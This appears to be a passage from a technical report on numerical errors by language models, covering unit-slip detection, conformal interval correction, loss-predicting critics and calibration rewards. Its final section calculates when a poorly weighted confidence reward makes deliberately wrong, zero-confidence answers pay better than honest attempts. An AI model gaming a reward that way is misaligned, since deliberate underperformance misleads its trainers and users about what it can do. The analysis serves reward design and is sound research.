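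Asking the same question again in different units can reveal an order-of-magnitude mistake. If a model answers 0.4 ml to one version and 400 ml to a version with the label in milligrams, at least one answer is wrong. The check can raise false alarms, because the model may make a new mistake with the new units.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain slips, and that a check flags 80% of the slips but also 10% of the other answers. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

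| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No slip | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the flagged answers, 40 / 135, or about 30%, contain slips. Among the unflagged answers, the slip rate falls from 5% to 10 / 865, or about 1.2%. If p is the slip rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of flagged answers that contain slips = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

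This check would be very useful to a person, who could review 135 answers instead of 1,000. Letting software rewrite every flagged answer would be a bad idea, because 70% of them have no slip. That share grows as slips become rarer, and at a slip rate of 1% it would be 92.5%.

The check could also make 99% intervals much narrower. In the section on Fermi questions, these intervals had to extend by a factor of about 1,000 each way when the slip rate was 3%. With this check, the slip rate among unflagged answers would fall to 0.7%, below the 1% of cases that the intervals can miss, so they would have to extend by a factor of only about 95. If the slip rate started at 5%, the remaining 1.2% would still be slightly above that limit.

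### Asking again in other units

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 simple arithmetic problems and 5,000 variants that kept every quantity the same, for example by changing 2 metres to 200 centimetres or 12 to "twelve". Five open models or model versions answered both the originals and the variants.

Four of the five models answered at least 97% of the problems correctly after a change of unit. Mistral Small 4 dropped from 98% to 70%. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly multiplied to get 3,630 centimetres, then answered 3,630 metres.

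With reasoning mode off, Mistral typically answered these problems in only 11 tokens, which leaves little room for a conversion step. The Qwen models, also with reasoning off, typically used 168 to 205 tokens.

Disagreement between versions would have been a good warning sign for Mistral. The rates in the paper imply these counts for the 3,600 problems:

| Mistral's answer to the original problem | Versions disagree | Versions agree |
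|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 102 | 10 |
| Right | 435 | 3,053 |

Checking whether Mistral's answers agreed across reworded versions of a problem would have caught 91% of the wrong answers and raised a false alarm on 12% of the right ones, so 19% of the warnings would have been correct. When all versions agreed, the answer was right 99.7% of the time. These figures include every type of rewording, not just changes of unit. Most of the false alarms occurred because Mistral solved the original problem but failed on the harder reworded version.

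A follow-up test used three versions of each of 120 easier problems and produced 122 disagreements across all the models and settings. Only one of these pointed to a wrong final answer. The models made hardly any mistakes on these problems, so the check had almost none to find. Rewording the question without changing its numbers or units caused only 15 disagreements.

### Checkers that share the mistake

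Asking again helps much more when a model has mishandled the right facts than when it has learned a wrong one. The model that used a figure for cement as the world's production of concrete would probably check its answer against the same figure and find no error.

If half of all slips come from false beliefs that the checker shares, the 80% detection rate in the earlier example falls to 40%. Only 17% of flagged answers would then contain slips, and 3.4% of unflagged answers would contain them, up from 1.2%.

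Bahaj and colleagues tested whether a model can improve its own intervals. They gave GPT-4o mini three intervals it produced earlier for the same question, and presented them as answers from a group of people. The model had to pick the most likely interval and then propose a better one. The table shows how often each type of interval contained the right answer, averaged over the five confidence levels.

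| Questions | Original intervals | Picked by the model | Newly proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.0% | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Medical | 60.3% | 60.6% | 51.0% |
| FinQA | 18.3% | 18.1% | 14.9% |

The intervals GPT-4o mini picked did about as well as randomly picked ones, so it couldn't identify the best of its answers. Its new intervals were clearly worse. Results were similar when it was given nine intervals instead of three. People give better intervals after seeing other people's answers, but GPT-4o mini was given only its own.

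This experiment doesn't test unit mistakes, because Bahaj and colleagues removed all questions whose answers included a unit. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) comes closer to testing them. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. In some cases, they changed the units partway through, so that a step gave 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes, for example. The step was still correct, but the model had to notice the new unit and convert to hours for the final answer.

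Changed units lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2%. Planting an arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15, lowered it by 18 points. Larger models resisted arithmetic errors much better than small ones, but size helped less with units. GPT-5.2 lost eight points from the changed units and seven from the arithmetic errors. GPT-4o mini lost 20 points from the changed units, and in one case it answered 9,600 seconds to a question that asked for minutes.

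Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that unit errors "frequently cascade silently" through a solution. Their results probably exaggerate the problem, because many of the questions don't specify a unit. If a question only asks how long something will take, and the answer is four hours, then 14,400 seconds is also correct, though odd.

### How common unit mistakes are

Even a perfect unit check would have caught less than 2% of any model's errors in *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test on the physics of solids and other condensed matter. Each model made roughly 300 to 460 errors, of which at most six involved units or dimensions. Misused physical concepts were the most common kind of error for almost every model.

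Unit mistakes were more common in medicine. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested models on 940 medical calculations and had another language model classify the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, 204 of about 2,460 errors (8%) were mistakes in unit conversion. One such mistake is to treat a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre. The correct value is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the result is 88 times too large.

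Renda and colleagues left Llama 3 8B out of their main analysis because it misinterpreted units, which made its average error "orders of magnitude larger" than the other models'. The paper's table of CRPS ratios still includes it, and on the health questions its CRPS was 19 times that of the estimate from five data points, compared with 2.8 times for the larger Llama 3 70B.

Excluding a model that misunderstood the task was reasonable, but it also removed the largest mistakes from a study of uncertainty, and someone using that model would still encounter them.

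The study's prompts contain a "Critical Unit Check". If a question asks for millions of dollars, the model should write 3.5 million as 3.5, because 3500000 would be wrong by a factor of a million. For lognormal distributions, the prompt also instructs the model to convert its parameters back into ordinary numbers and compare them with what it expected. Two of the study's ways of asking for a distribution contain the same unit warning, so comparing them can't show how many mistakes it prevented.

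### Self-review, code and reference tables

Wang and colleagues also show how the number of each type of error changes when a model reviews its own work or uses tools. The table gives the counts for Llama 3.1 8B with each method.

| Method | Unit conversion | Arithmetic | Wrong formula | Missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 204 | 426 | 757 | 308 |
| Reviewing its own answer | 46 | 101 | 818 | 716 |
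| Writing code | 181 | 91 | 776 | 430 |
| Looking up the formula | 107 | 318 | 211 | 142 |
| Looking up the formula and writing code | 83 | 74 | 170 | 131 |

With self-review, unit mistakes fell by 77%, but the model's accuracy on questions that required an equation dropped from 8.3% to 6.8%. Missing inputs more than doubled, which may explain some of the fall in unit mistakes, because a calculation that leaves out the creatinine level can't convert it wrongly. Self-review made little difference to the larger GPT-4o, whose accuracy on these questions rose from 43.9% to 44.9%.

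Code removed most of the arithmetic errors but hardly any of the unit errors. A program that receives the number 134 without a unit will calculate with 134. Looking up the formula was more effective, probably because a full formula specifies the units of its inputs. A program that kept "micromoles per litre" attached to the number could have raised an error when the number was used as milligrams per decilitre, because the conversion requires the molar mass of creatinine.

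A correct formula with a strict unit check can't fix wrong inputs. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), the best run made 146 errors. In 80 of them, the model had taken at least one wrong value from the patient's notes. The other 66 came from the calculation tool the model generated, a category that includes using the wrong unit.

The reference used for checking can also contain errors, as the answer keys for Fermi questions do. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in the calculators behind the medical benchmark that Wang and colleagues started from. One calculator converted doses from fentanyl patches with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, which made the result about 18 times too small. Another multiplied by a conversion factor when it should have divided.

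*AI Buckingham* (2026) measured the benefit and harm of an external check in a system that searches for physical laws. A language model first assigns dimensions to each quantity. A checker compares these with reference records, and the model can then revise its answer once. The check raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 points for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini, the newest model, made only isolated mistakes, so there was less to correct. In a problem about grains of sand, the model's initial dimensions were all correct, but six trials failed because the checker's corrections and citations didn't pass a consistency test.

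The most accurate checker in this section doesn't use a language model. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the equation encoded in a simulation's input file and compares it with the intended one. The program accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged. Of the 1,313 changes that altered the physics, it flagged 1,286 (98%) and accepted none.

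These rates depend on comparing against the right equation. Song and colleagues also had a language model infer the intended equation from the user's request. If it misread the request, the check used the wrong equation, and repairs based on that check could be worse than those from the model's ordinary self-review. As the researchers corrected the misreadings, the repairs became better than those from self-review.

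When a language model has to find mistakes by reading, the 80% detection rate assumed earlier can be far too optimistic. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts with planted errors and found 12% of them. Prompting the models to verify the content raised this to 22%. With a 22% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, a check would only reduce a 5% slip rate to 4.4%.

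### Detection by size of error

Larger errors should be easier to catch. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) is the only study here that reports how detection changes with error size. It changed one number in the financial statements of large American companies, usually by 0.5% to 20%, and asked models whether the statements were consistent. It compared the models with a conventional program that checked 15 accounting rules. This table shows the percentage of errors that each model and the program detected, with false alarms on unchanged statements in the last row.

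| Size of error | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Accounting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| 1% to under 5% | 100 | 88 | 44 |
| 5% to under 20% | 100 | 93 | 53 |
| 20% or more | 100 | 93 | 47 |
| False alarms | 0 | 74 | 0 |

None of the three detected larger errors more reliably than smaller ones. This is expected for the accounting rules, because a program that checks whether net income is the same in two places catches a discrepancy of any size but misses even a large error in a number that no rule covers. Each row contains only 15 or 16 errors, so the small differences mean little.

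Claude's perfect score is partly due to how Panda inserted the errors. Changing 532 million by 0.5% gives 534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the changed numbers, Claude found 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms.

Most of the other models raised too many false alarms. Nine of the 14 flagged at least 95% of the unchanged statements, and seven of these flagged every one. A model that flags every statement catches all the errors, but its flags don't help distinguish wrong statements from correct ones. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and objected that the company reported $35 billion in current assets. The addition was right, but the $35 billion included other assets that the statement didn't list. The prompt probably contributed to the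 false alarms by asking the models to check simplified sums of this kind.

An error of 20% is a log error of less than 0.1, so these results don't show how well models detect errors by a factor of ten or a thousand. No published detection rates seem to exist for errors that large. Wang and colleagues count errors by type, and Aravindan and Kejriwal report only whether the final answer was right. Atta-Duncan counts the errors at each power of ten, but doesn't report how many of each size the comparison between versions caught. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test on heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, has a separate category for answers with the right order of magnitude, but groups all answers further off as wrong.

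Many checks also don't report the size of the errors they find. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) notes that a typical fact-checking model can only report that the source doesn't support a claim, whether the claim contains a typo or is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Such models can also reject a correct number because it is in a different unit or in scientific notation. Comparing two numerical answers avoids the first problem by showing how far apart they are. If a model answers 3,630 metres to one version of the boards question and 36.3 metres to another, the answers differ by exactly two orders of magnitude, which suggests a missed conversion from centimetres.

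## Correcting intervals and training models to predict their errors

Someone who knows the right answers to a few hundred questions can measure how much too narrow a model's intervals are and widen its later ones to match. With tens of thousands of right answers, they can train a model to predict how large its errors will be.

### Widening every interval by the same amount

*LLMs are Overconfident* uses a *conformal adjustment*, which widens intervals by an amount measured on held-out questions so that coverage reaches its target on average. FermiEval has 500 training questions in addition to its 500 test questions. If the adjustment uses all 500, it works like this on the log10 scale:

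1. Ask the model for an interval from L to U for each training question.
2. Measure how far the true value y lies outside the interval: distance = max(L − y, y − U). The distance is negative if the true value is inside.
3. Sort the 500 distances from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, take the 451st, because 0.9 × 501 = 450.9 and the method rounds up. For a 99% target, take the 496th.
4. Lower the bottom of every new interval by this distance and raise the top by the same distance.

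If a new question comes from the same pool as the 500, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 451st is therefore at least 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds however the model chose its bounds, so the method would reach 90% coverage even if the model wrote them at random.

The adjustment brought the coverage of all three commercial models close to the stated probabilities. It also lowered every interval score:

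| Stated probability | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Grok | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30.96 → 21.57 | 27.92 → 20.78 | 28.93 → 23.32 | 25.2% |
| 95% | 63.73 → 43.62 | 55.58 → 42.68 | 59.25 → 42.57 | 27.8% |
| 99% | 321.91 → 122.24 | 237.57 → 108.98 | 318.56 → 125.31 | 59.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a 54% reduction, which matches the result for GPT-4o mini alone at the 99% level. GPT-4o mini's adjusted intervals also scored better at every level than the ones built from its token probabilities.

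The scores show that the intervals became much wider. At the 90% level, GPT-4o mini originally missed 37% of the answers. Moving both ends of each interval outward by one order of magnitude would have reduced the penalty for each miss by 20 points, or 7.4 points averaged over all answers, and added 2 points for the extra width. The score would then have fallen by 5.4, but it fell by 7.14. The bounds and answers are all whole powers of ten, so each end must have moved by at least two orders of magnitude. An interval from 10^5 to 10^7 would have become 10^3 to 10^9 or wider.

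### What the worst misses cost

The 99% scores also help with a question from the section on coverage, which is whether GPT-4o mini's misses were mostly large or included a few enormous ones. Suppose the adjusted intervals still miss 1% of the test questions, or five. Let q be the correction and m the average distance by which those five answers lie outside the adjusted intervals. The average score is then:

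original width + 2q + 200 × 0.01 × m = original width + 2 × (q + m)

The sum q + m is how far those five answers lay outside the original intervals. If the original intervals were about three orders of magnitude wide, a score of 108.98 means that q + m is about 53. Those five answers would then account for 265 of the roughly 586 orders of magnitude in the total for all 180 misses, and the other 175 would average 1.8. So there were probably a few enormous misses and many moderate ones.

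These misses are probably slips, because an error of 53 orders of magnitude is too large to come from not knowing about pennies or ants. For example, the model might have written 60 to mean sixty, which the benchmark would read as 10^60.

At the 99% level, the correction is the fifth-largest of the 500 distances, and at 99.8%, the highest level that FermiEval tests, it is the largest. A handful of slips can therefore determine how much wider every interval becomes, and so can wrong answer keys. If 5.5% of the keys were wrong, as in realFP, about 27 of the 500 training questions would have wrong keys.

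### Average coverage and hard questions

The adjustment widens every interval by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the widths or their correlation with the errors. If the model gave its worst answer one of the narrowest intervals, that interval is still one of the narrowest afterwards.

Average coverage can also hide a difference between easy and hard questions. In an earlier example, half the questions were easy and half were hard, and the standard deviation of the log errors was 0.1 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones. The table shows what happens when a correction brings average coverage to 90%.

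| Original half-widths (easy, hard) | Correction | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.41 | Add 0.23 each way | 99.8% | 80% |
| 0.08 and 0.41 | Multiply by 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | Multiply by 1.6 | 99.9% | 80% |

Adding a constant makes the intervals far too wide on the easy questions and leaves them too narrow on the hard ones. Multiplying fixes both problems, but only if the original widths are in the right proportion, which they aren't in the third row.

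Without strong assumptions, no correction based on a finite amount of data can guarantee the right coverage for each question separately, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes.

### Corrections that depend on the question

Hobor and colleagues use the multiplying version on their questions about population statistics. They divide each error by the width of the model's interval, find the ratio that covers 95% of the held-out questions, and multiply the widths of new intervals accordingly. They do this separately for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. Coverage rose from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most combinations.

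Within each combination, the order of the widths again stays the same. The researchers also measure the correction from very little data, using 30% of the valid responses to each dataset's 100 questions. With 30 responses, the rule selects the largest ratio, so one bad answer determines the width of all the other intervals. A 95% target needs at least 19 responses, but the researchers flag a group as too small only if it has fewer than 15.

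The new intervals are symmetric around the model's estimate, so they can't correct a bias. On percentages from the American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Suppose a model estimates 18%, with an interval from 15% to 21%, and the true value is 40.3%. To include the true value, the correction has to widen the interval to about −4% to 40%. Half of the added width is below the estimate, where it doesn't help, and some of it covers negative percentages, which are impossible.

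Other methods estimate the difficulty of each question separately. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) divides each distance by its predicted size for that input. The paper applies this method to factual claims in text, but the same idea would work for numbers. The method can change how questions rank by interval width, because two questions with identical intervals can get different corrections. The quality of the new ranking depends on how well the method predicts difficulty.

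FermiEval's formula comes from *conformalized quantile regression*, which normally starts with intervals from a model trained to predict quantiles. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) compared this method with other conformal methods on the scores that language models give when they grade texts. The method reached 90% coverage almost everywhere, but with the widest intervals. Several methods with narrower intervals often had coverage below 85%.

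### When an outsider can predict the errors

Predicting which answers will be badly wrong is called *loss prediction*, where "loss" is any measure of error. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines what it means if a second model can predict a model's loss better than the model itself can. The paper proves its results for yes-or-no questions to which the model assigns a probability, such as whether the truth lies inside a 90% interval.

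Take the first row of the table above, rounding the coverage to 100% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones. The loss is the squared difference between the stated probability of 0.9 and the outcome, which is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A hit therefore costs 0.01 and a miss costs 0.81. If the model is right about the 90%, its expected loss is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

This is the model's implied estimate of its own loss, and it is correct on average. But an outsider who can recognise the hard questions would correctly predict a loss of 0.01 for the easy ones and 0.17 for the hard ones, and so would know more about the model's errors than anyone could infer from the model's own 90%.

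The theorem states that an outsider can have this advantage only if the model is miscalibrated on some recognisable group of questions, here the hard ones. Calibration within every group that a given set of tests can pick out is called *multicalibration*. The advantage is the amount by which the outsider lowers the average squared error of the loss estimate, which is 0.08² = 0.0064 in the example. The theorem gives bounds in both directions:

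½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

The two maxima are over slightly different sets of loss predictors, and the error weights some stated probabilities more than others. In practice, a successful outsider also shows how to improve the model. In the example, the model should widen its intervals on the hard questions and narrow them on the easy ones, which eliminates the outsider's advantage.

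A model can estimate its own loss perfectly without knowing any of the answers. For example, if it assigns a probability of 50% on every yes-or-no question, its squared loss is always exactly 0.25.

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on data about loan defaults and bank marketing. Loss predictors had almost no advantage over well-calibrated models, such as logistic regression, but a larger advantage over poorly calibrated ones. An outsider can still do better than a well-trained model if it has information the model lacks. For example, a hospital that buys a program to read X-rays also has the patients' medical histories.

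*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to systems that answer only the questions they are most confident about. It finds that the gap between a system's ranking and the oracle's depends closely on how well the system can predict its own errors.

For numerical answers, the theorem covers whether an interval misses, but not by how much. And if a model gives only a single number, with no interval or probability, the outsider has no estimate from the model to beat.

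### Reusing the critic

Dhaliwal and colleagues obtain a loss predictor as a by-product of training. They use PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that trains two networks at once. The *actor* is the language model that writes the answers. The *critic* predicts the reward that the actor's text will receive, and PPO reinforces answers that receive more than the critic predicted. Developers usually have no use for the critic after training, but if the reward depends on the size of the error, the critic has learned to predict that size.

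They call the method CARE-PPO and test two rewards:

- *Linear*: reward = −error, so an estimate that is 12 grams off earns −12.
- *Gaussian*: reward = 8 × exp(−error² / 200). Dividing by 8 gives a confidence between 0 and 1, which is 0.75 for an error of 7.5 grams, 0.61 for 10 grams and 0.01 for 30 grams.

The Gaussian reward is easier to read as a confidence score, but it is nearly zero for every error above 30 grams, so the critic can't learn to tell an error of 30 grams from one of 300. The linear reward preserves this difference, and a critic trained perfectly on it would output the expected error in grams, which is very close to the quantity this report is about.

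The actors were Qwen-3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They learned to estimate carbohydrates from 26,549 written meal descriptions and the prices of household appliances from 16,082 product listings. The table shows mean absolute errors on 4,826 new meals and 3,784 new products. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate worked solutions, and *right/wrong reward* is PPO that counts an estimate as right if it is within 7.5 grams or 5 dollars of the true value.

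| Training | Meals, 4B | Meals, 8B | Prices, 4B | Prices, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.07 g | 15.37 g | $18.77 | $18.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.23 g | 9.51 g | $12.48 | $11.59 |
| Right/wrong reward | 14.58 g | 12.38 g | $14.97 | $15.03 |
| Linear reward | 11.07 g | 11.43 g | $12.56 | $12.69 |
| Gaussian reward | 11.50 g | 10.42 g | $14.37 | $13.57 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the smallest errors in all four columns. It did much worse on AUSE, which takes the order in which answers would be dropped based on a signal and compares it with the best possible order. The next table gives each critic's AUSE, where lower is better. The first two models have no critic, so their rows show the best result from stated confidence, token probabilities or entropy.

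| Training | Meals, 4B | Meals, 8B | Prices, 4B | Prices, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02 | 5.96 | 7.86 | 11.89 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.23 | 4.42 | 7.39 | 7.05 |
| Right/wrong reward, critic | 3.70 | 2.93 | 2.86 | 2.94 |
| Linear reward, critic | 2.94 | 2.59 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| Gaussian reward, critic | 3.18 | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.52 |

The critic also predicts errors far better than the same model's stated confidence does. After training with the linear reward, the 8B model's stated confidence in its prices had an AUSE of 7.55 at best, compared with 2.86 for the critic.

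### How much the critic has learned

The critic trained on right and wrong answers comes close to the other two. Dhaliwal and colleagues conclude that a reward aligned with the error improves the confidence estimates further. But AUSE shrinks when the errors shrink, and the actors trained on error size were more accurate. Dividing each critic's AUSE by its actor's mean error gives 0.19 to 0.25 for the right/wrong reward, 0.22 to 0.26 for the linear reward and 0.19 to 0.27 for the Gaussian reward. On this measure, there is no sign that training on error size improved the ranking.

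One reason may be that on these tasks, answers that are less likely to be close also tend to have larger errors. An estimate for a complicated meal is both less likely to be within 7.5 grams of the true value and more likely to be off by 40 grams. The town and vitamin examples in the first section were different because both answers had the same chance of being wrong, so a critic trained only on right and wrong would give them the same score.

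Chance differences between training runs also make the small gaps hard to interpret. When the researchers varied the width of the Gaussian reward from 8 to 12 grams, the 4B model's mean error on meals ranged from 11.72 to 15.92 grams with no clear pattern, and its AUSE ranged from 3.06 to 3.70. That 0.64 difference in AUSE is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst critics in the first column.

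Two missing comparisons would show how much of the critic's success comes from recognising errors. The simplest is to rank answers by size alone, which might do fairly well because an estimate of 120 grams is likely to be off by more grams than an estimate of 5. The other is a probe trained on the same labelled examples, since the critic learned from thousands of right answers while stated confidence and token probabilities had no training on errors. A probe on the fine-tuned model might give both the smallest errors and good confidence estimates.

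AUSE also doesn't show whether the critic's predicted errors are the right size. The study doesn't compare them with the actual errors in grams or dollars, although the linear reward would make this easy.

### New languages and new products

The researchers then tested the models on 500 meal descriptions in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic, and on 4,000 electronics products. The models had trained only on English meals and appliances. These are the results for the 8B models:

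| Training | Meals, mean error | Meals, AUSE | Electronics, mean error | Electronics, AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.95 g | 12.23 | $16.88 | 13.05 |
| Right/wrong reward | 23.36 g | 5.96 | $17.25 | 4.86 |
| Linear reward | 20.64 g | 4.92 | $17.01 | 3.49 |
| Gaussian reward | 24.26 g | 5.76 | $15.79 | 3.66 |

Supervised fine-tuning no longer had the smallest error on the meals or on the 8B model's electronics prices, though it still had the smallest error for electronics among the 4B models. The critics' rankings remained good. For the linear reward, AUSE on the meals rose from 2.59 to 4.92, roughly in proportion to the errors, which nearly doubled. It is unknown whether the critic also predicted larger errors. If it still predicted errors of about 11 grams, its ranking would be useful but its predictions would be far too low.

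Fine-tuning on numbers can also make a model give estimates where none makes sense. Dhaliwal and colleagues sent the meal models 500 unrelated requests. The fine-tuned 4B model treated 73% of them as meals. When asked for a limerick, for example, it answered that the limerick has 23.53 grams of carbohydrate. The untrained model treated 33% of the requests as meals, compared with 29% after training with the linear reward and 8% with the Gaussian one. The linear reward deducts 500 points for failing to give a number, which may have taught the model to always give one.

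The critic adds only 2.4% to the time an answer takes. But it is a second network, and its estimate doesn't appear in the actor's text, so users would benefit only if the developer kept the critic and displayed its output. In Gollakota and colleagues' terms, the critic is an outsider. Its large advantage suggests that the actor's own confidence leaves out information that the actor's text contains.

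### Training on quantiles

A model can also learn to output its uncertainty directly. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of Mistral-7B that produces words with one that produces 200 quantiles of a price. They trained the whole network with the pinball loss on 500,000 Amazon products, 350,000 used cars and 8,000 boats.

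| | Amazon products | Used cars | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the median | 16.9% | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Mean error, trained on single prices | 20.8% | 9.8% | 24.0% |
| Average calibration error | 4.2 points | 5.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Width of 95% interval, relative to price | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.28 |

Learning the whole distribution improved the central estimate as well, probably in part because outliers affect the pinball loss less than squared error.

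The calibration error is the gap between the share of prices below each quantile and the intended share, averaged over all 200 quantiles. An average gap of 4.2 points is small in the middle of the distribution but serious at the ends. If the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles were each 4.2 points too close to the centre, a 95% interval would cover only 86.6% of the prices.

A much simpler method, which looked up the prices of similar products and used their spread as the distribution, was better calibrated but less sharp. On Amazon products, its calibration error was only 1 point, but the width of its 95% intervals was more than six times the price.

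The widths and errors in the table are in the same order, with cars lowest and boats highest. This suggests that the model's uncertainty matches the difficulty of each market, but not necessarily that of each product. The data were also unusually clean. Vedula and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove listings with implausible prices, including from the test sets. It removed about 100,000 Amazon products, and human reviewers agreed with more than 94% of its judgements. Because of this filtering, the results don't show how the model would handle a price that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

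The model can no longer write text, so it can't explain a price or answer a follow-up question.

### Rewarding a useful spread

Reinforcement learning can improve the spread of a model's repeated answers and leave its ability to write intact. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* samples 12 answers to each question and rewards them as a group, using the CRPS with its sign reversed:

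reward = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between two answers)

The first part favours accuracy and the second favours spread. Each answer then gets credit for how much the group's reward would fall without it. If the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, a reward based on squared error would rank 8 last. With this method, 4 and 8 each get 0.36 and 3 gets 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the truth and 3 adds little to what 4 contributes.

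The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to predict how fast programs run, how much memory they use and three properties of molecules. After a correction that rescales the spread, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 points with the new reward, 15 with supervised fine-tuning and 42 with a reward based on squared error. The squared-error reward probably did so badly because it pushes all the answers towards the same number, and rescaling cannot widen a spread of zero.

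The new reward also produced the closest match between the spread and the error on individual questions, and more accurate averages. On the program-speed task, the share of training examples with answers on both sides of the true value rose from 38% to 54%.

For a question with one fixed answer, though, a model still gets the highest reward by giving that answer 12 times. If it memorised its training questions, it would learn to repeat the same answer, which could make it overconfident on new questions.

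*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) applies the CRPS without sampling answers. It chooses a few random thresholds, uses the token probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to answer below each one, and compares that probability with whether the true value is below the threshold. This penalizes probability on numbers far from the true value more heavily than probability on close ones, which ordinary training on tokens does not ensure.

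### Scoring rules as rewards

Several studies reward models for stating accurate confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident wrong answers especially heavily. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to forecast events under five different scores. None of these methods accounts for the size of a numerical error.

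Combining rewards for accuracy and confidence can also backfire. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed combinations lowered accuracy, mainly on harder questions. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly and w the weight of the confidence score. If the model does its best and states p honestly, its expected reward is:

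p − w × p × (1 − p)

If a model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, its reward is 0. This is better than the expected reward for an honest attempt whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is below 1 − 1/w, where w is the weight on the Brier penalty. With w = 1.5, the model gets more reward on average by giving up on every question that it has less than a one-in-three chance of getting right. With w = 1, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never below 0.

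The interval score wouldn't create this incentive, because a deliberately wrong interval only adds to the penalty. It would also directly reward a model for giving wide intervals where its errors are large. But it seems to have been used rarely, if ever, as the reward for stated intervals.

One difficulty would be the size of the penalty. At the 99% level, a miss by 53 orders of magnitude adds 10,600 points, which would outweigh every other answer in the same round of training. A cap on the penalty would prevent this. But once a miss is beyond the cap, widening the interval slightly no longer reduces the penalty, so training would do little to make the model allow for its very largest errors.
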